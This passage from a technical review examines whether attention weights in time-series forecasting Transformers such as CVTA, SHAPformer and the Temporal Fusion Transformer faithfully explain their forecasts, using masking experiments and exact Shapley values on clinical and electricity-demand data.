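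| Variables masked | Change in squared error |
|---|---|
| Three most attended | +0.0417 |
| Three least attended | −0.0000112 |

Masking the top three variables made the model's error about 19 times as large as its ordinary value of about 0.00226. The effect varied widely between targets. The error rose from 0.0015 to 0.1996 for oxygen saturation, but only from 0.064 to 0.076 for troponin I, a marker of heart damage.

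This is strong evidence that attention affects CVTA's output. CVTA has no residual connection around its attention layers, so information from other variables can reach the forecast only through attention. This may explain why the result differs from PatchTST's.

The evidence for faithfulness is weaker, because the two conditions move very different amounts of weight. If the masked variables hold a share $m$ of the attention, masking them changes the attention output by

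$$\frac{m}{1-m}\,(\bar v-\bar v_{\text{masked}}),$$

where $\bar v$ is the original output and $\bar v_{\text{masked}}$ is the weighted average of the masked variables' value vectors. In one forecast of creatinine, a measure of kidney function, creatinine's own latest value had a weight of 0.84 and the top three variables had 0.91 between them. The factor in front is then about 10. The three least attended variables can have held at most 0.3% in total, which makes their factor about 0.003. Unless their value vectors were enormous, masking them could hardly have changed anything.

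That exception is worth ruling out because Pruthi and colleagues trained a text model that gave pronouns tiny weights and compensated with very large vectors. This test would have detected that. The second row of the table is therefore informative, though a random ranking of variables with the same total weights would be a more demanding comparison.

Rescaling also makes the first row hard to interpret. In the creatinine example, it multiplies every remaining weight by about 11, so variables that the network had learned to use in tiny amounts dominate. The error after masking was about four times that of the worst of the 13 other models Joshi and Hauskrecht tested on this dataset, which suggests that the masked network was producing strange forecasts as well as lacking information.

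Serrano and Smith, whose procedure Joshi and Hauskrecht adapted, compared attention with other rankings and found that gradients often identified influential states better. CVTA's test doesn't compare attention with another ranking. It also measures error rather than the change in the forecast, and it doesn't show whether a variable raised or lowered the forecast.

### Weights that ignore the readings

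CVTA's weights have a further limit as explanations of individual forecasts. The score that target variable $g$ gives to variable $f$ is

$$s_{gf}=\frac{q_g\cdot k_f(\delta_f,m_f)}{\sqrt D},$$

where the query $q_g$ is a fixed vector for each target, $D$ is its length, $\delta_f$ is the time since the last measurement of $f$, adjusted for how far ahead the forecast is, and $m_f$ records whether anyone has measured it. The measured value enters only the value vector. The slope branch works the same way, so two patients measured at the same times get identical attention weights, however different their results.

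Joshi and Hauskrecht present a patient whose lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply, rose from 16.96 to 22.42. CVTA forecast 21.33. They give plausible medical reasons for the two largest attention weights, 0.22 on bicarbonate and 0.17 on lactate itself. But CVTA would have assigned the same weights to a patient with normal lactate and the same measurement times, so the weights can't explain why this forecast was high.

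The formula for the forecast is more informative. Of the 21.33, 16.96 is the previous lactate value, which bypasses attention. Attention over recent values added 4.13, and attention over slopes added 0.24. A doctor would need the value vectors and the feed-forward layer as well as the attention weights to find which variables supplied the 4.13.

### Using attention masks to compute Shapley values

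In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026) use the attention weights in their model, SHAPformer, to hide parts of the input and then measure how the forecast changes, rather than treating the weights as scores.

SHAPformer forecasts the next 168 hours from the past 168. Hertel and colleagues divide the inputs into one group for each of the seven past days of demand and one for each other variable, such as temperature or day of the week. To hide a day, they set the attention scores of its 24 tokens to minus infinity, so the softmax gives those tokens a weight of zero. They can hide a variable with a similar attention step inside each token.

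A network trained only on complete inputs might behave oddly when half of them are missing. Each group of inputs is therefore hidden with a probability of 50% during training, so the network learns to forecast from whatever remains. This avoids the main difficulty with deletion tests on time series, which is having to invent a replacement for each missing reading.

On real data there are 13 groups, which form $2^{13}=8{,}192$ subsets. SHAPformer makes a forecast for every subset and combines the results into Shapley values, which are exact for these groups because no subsets are left out. Hertel and colleagues use a variant called Owen values, which first assigns a share to past demand as a whole, alongside the other variables, and then divides that share among the seven days. Each of the 168 forecast hours gets its own signed scores, in the same units as the forecast.

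In one forecast starting on 17 December 2019, past demand lowered the forecast for the third to seventh days. The last two input days, when average demand was lower, had an especially strong effect.

The table compares accuracy and computing resources used on electricity demand data from a German grid operator. The last column uses synthetic data and gives the average error, in percentage points, in each variable's share of importance. Three of the methods explain an ordinary Transformer by sampling replacement values.

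| Model and explanation | Forecast error (MW) | Training (hours) | Time per explanation (seconds) | Importance error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, KernelSHAP | 263.1 | 0.26 | 137 | 11.09 |
| Transformer, PermutationSHAP | 263.1 | 0.26 | 484 | 7.98 |
| Transformer, WindowSHAP | 263.1 | 0.26 | 3.5 | 5.41 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 390.8 | 1.84 | 0.03 | 8.04 |
| SHAPformer | 265.9 | 3.46 | 0.60 | 1.64 |

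Training SHAPformer to handle hidden inputs reduced its accuracy by about 1% on this dataset, but it was the most accurate of the tested models on electricity prices. Hertel and colleagues' preprint reports a spread of about 9 MW between training runs for both SHAPformer and the ordinary Transformer, so the 2.8 MW gap between them is negligible. Training took 13 times as long, which seems reasonable for anyone who needs to explain thousands of forecasts.

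Much of SHAPformer's speed comes from the groups. WindowSHAP uses the same groups with ordinary sampling and is 137 times as fast as PermutationSHAP. Attention masks make SHAPformer about six times faster than WindowSHAP on this dataset. On the synthetic data, with one more group and a larger network, SHAPformer was slower, taking 21.9 seconds compared with 7.8 for WindowSHAP.

### The Temporal Fusion Transformer against known answers

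Researchers often treat the Temporal Fusion Transformer's variable-selection weights as measures of how important each input is. *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* (2025), for example, uses them to rank the weather inputs to river-flow forecasts. Precipitation ranks first and solar radiation second, well ahead of temperature. Hertel and colleagues' synthetic data offer a way to check such rankings.

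One test used 120,000 two-week demand series generated by a known process with daily and weekly patterns, holidays, a seasonal effect and a variable that multiplies the load. Two further inputs were pure noise. The correct attributions were Shapley values computed for the process itself by redrawing hidden inputs 1,000 times while preserving the dependencies between inputs.

The Temporal Fusion Transformer forecast these series as well as the ordinary Transformer did, so it had learned the task. But its importance shares were off by 8.04 points on average, and it gave some weight to the noise inputs. SHAPformer's shares were off by 1.64 points on average, and it gave the noise almost no weight, though it underestimated the effect of the month. The Temporal Fusion Transformer's importance shares varied by 5.57 points between training runs on the German data, and SHAPformer's varied by 1.60.

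This is good evidence against reading variable-selection weights as Shapley shares, but weaker evidence that the weights misrepresent the model. The Temporal Fusion Transformer produces separate sets of weights for past and future inputs, and neither was designed to match Shapley values. KernelSHAP, which does estimate Shapley values, had an even larger error. The experiment concerns weights on variables, so it doesn't show whether the model's attention over past hours is faithful.

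The correct answers also describe the data rather than any of the networks, which gives SHAPformer a built-in advantage. If training minimises squared error, the best forecast from a subset of inputs is the average outcome given those inputs, which is close to how Hertel and colleagues defined the correct answers. The sampling methods, by contrast, fill in hidden inputs without preserving most of the links between them.

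Hertel and colleagues argue that SHAPformer is true to both the model and the data. The two can differ when inputs are correlated. Suppose demand was 4 kWh above average on Thursday and 3 kWh above on Friday, and the model's forecast, also measured from the average, simply equals Friday's value when it sees both days. If Friday is hidden, it forecasts 2 kWh, because Friday's deviation is typically half of Thursday's. If both are hidden, it forecasts zero. Thursday's Shapley value is then

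$$\tfrac12\big[(2-0)+(3-3)\big]=1\text{ kWh},$$

and Friday's is 2 kWh. Thursday gets a third of the credit, although changing Thursday's reading would not change the actual forecast. The score is faithful to how the network behaves across all subsets, but a grid operator could easily misread it as the effect of Thursday's reading on this forecast.

### What grouping gives up

A score for a whole day can show that something about Thursday mattered, but it can't locate a faulty reading at 3 a.m. Scoring all 168 hours separately would require about $4\times10^{50}$ subsets. Even a second week of history would add seven groups and multiply the number of subsets by 128, increasing the running time from 0.6 seconds to more than a minute. Hertel and colleagues suggest evaluating only some of the subsets in such cases, but the values would then no longer be exact.

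The groups for other variables are even coarser. Temperature is one group covering both the past week and the coming week, so its score combines the effect of last Monday's heat with that of tomorrow's forecast.

When SHAPformer hides a day, it stops all other tokens from attending to that day's tokens, which removes their positional encodings along with their readings. The remaining days keep their original positions. This avoids both problems of ordinary deletion, where either the deleted day's positional encodings remain or the later hours move up to fill the gap.

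However, hiding a day's demand also hides that day's temperature and calendar entries, because they share the same tokens. Hertel and colleagues assume that these entries are useless without the demand. That may be true of the hour of the day, but a cold spell last week could help predict next week's demand even without last week's demand figures. A day's score therefore reflects everything recorded for that day, as well as the day's position.

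Hiding a variable, by contrast, leaves the tokens and their positional encodings in place. If the hour of the day is hidden, the network can still infer it from the point where the day of the week changes. The score for the hour then measures what the hour adds to this other information.

### Which claims the tests support

| Claim about attention | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It has a stable pattern | Akamatsu and Yamanaka compared daily profiles | Yes, with an average correlation of 0.83 |
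| It responds to the input | Akamatsu and Yamanaka replaced the weather | Yes, though effects on the forecast are unknown |
| It affects the output | Liang and colleagues made the weights uniform | Little effect on PatchTST's average error |
| It affects the output | Joshi and Hauskrecht masked the top three variables | Yes, strongly |
| It explains a particular output | Akamatsu and Yamanaka compared peak times | Not for the timing of the peak |

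These claims need separate evidence. CVTA's attention has a large effect on its forecasts but doesn't depend on the measured values. The Panama model's attention responds to the weather, but nobody has shown that its forecasts depend on that response. Likewise, the nuclear forecaster's pooling weights tended to rise around abrupt events, but that correlation doesn't measure their effect on the output.

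Some of the missing tests would be easy to run. Akamatsu and Yamanaka could make the 24 weights uniform in their trained model and check whether the forecast peak moves. Joshi and Hauskrecht could rank variables by weight times value and see whether masking the top three then changes the forecasts more.

SHAPformer would allow a more direct test of whether attention explains individual forecasts. It has ordinary attention weights over the past seven days and exact Shapley values for the same days, both from a network trained to work with days missing. For each forecast, one could add up the attention on each day and compare the ranking of days by attention with their ranking by Shapley value. This would show how often the most attended day also has the largest effect.
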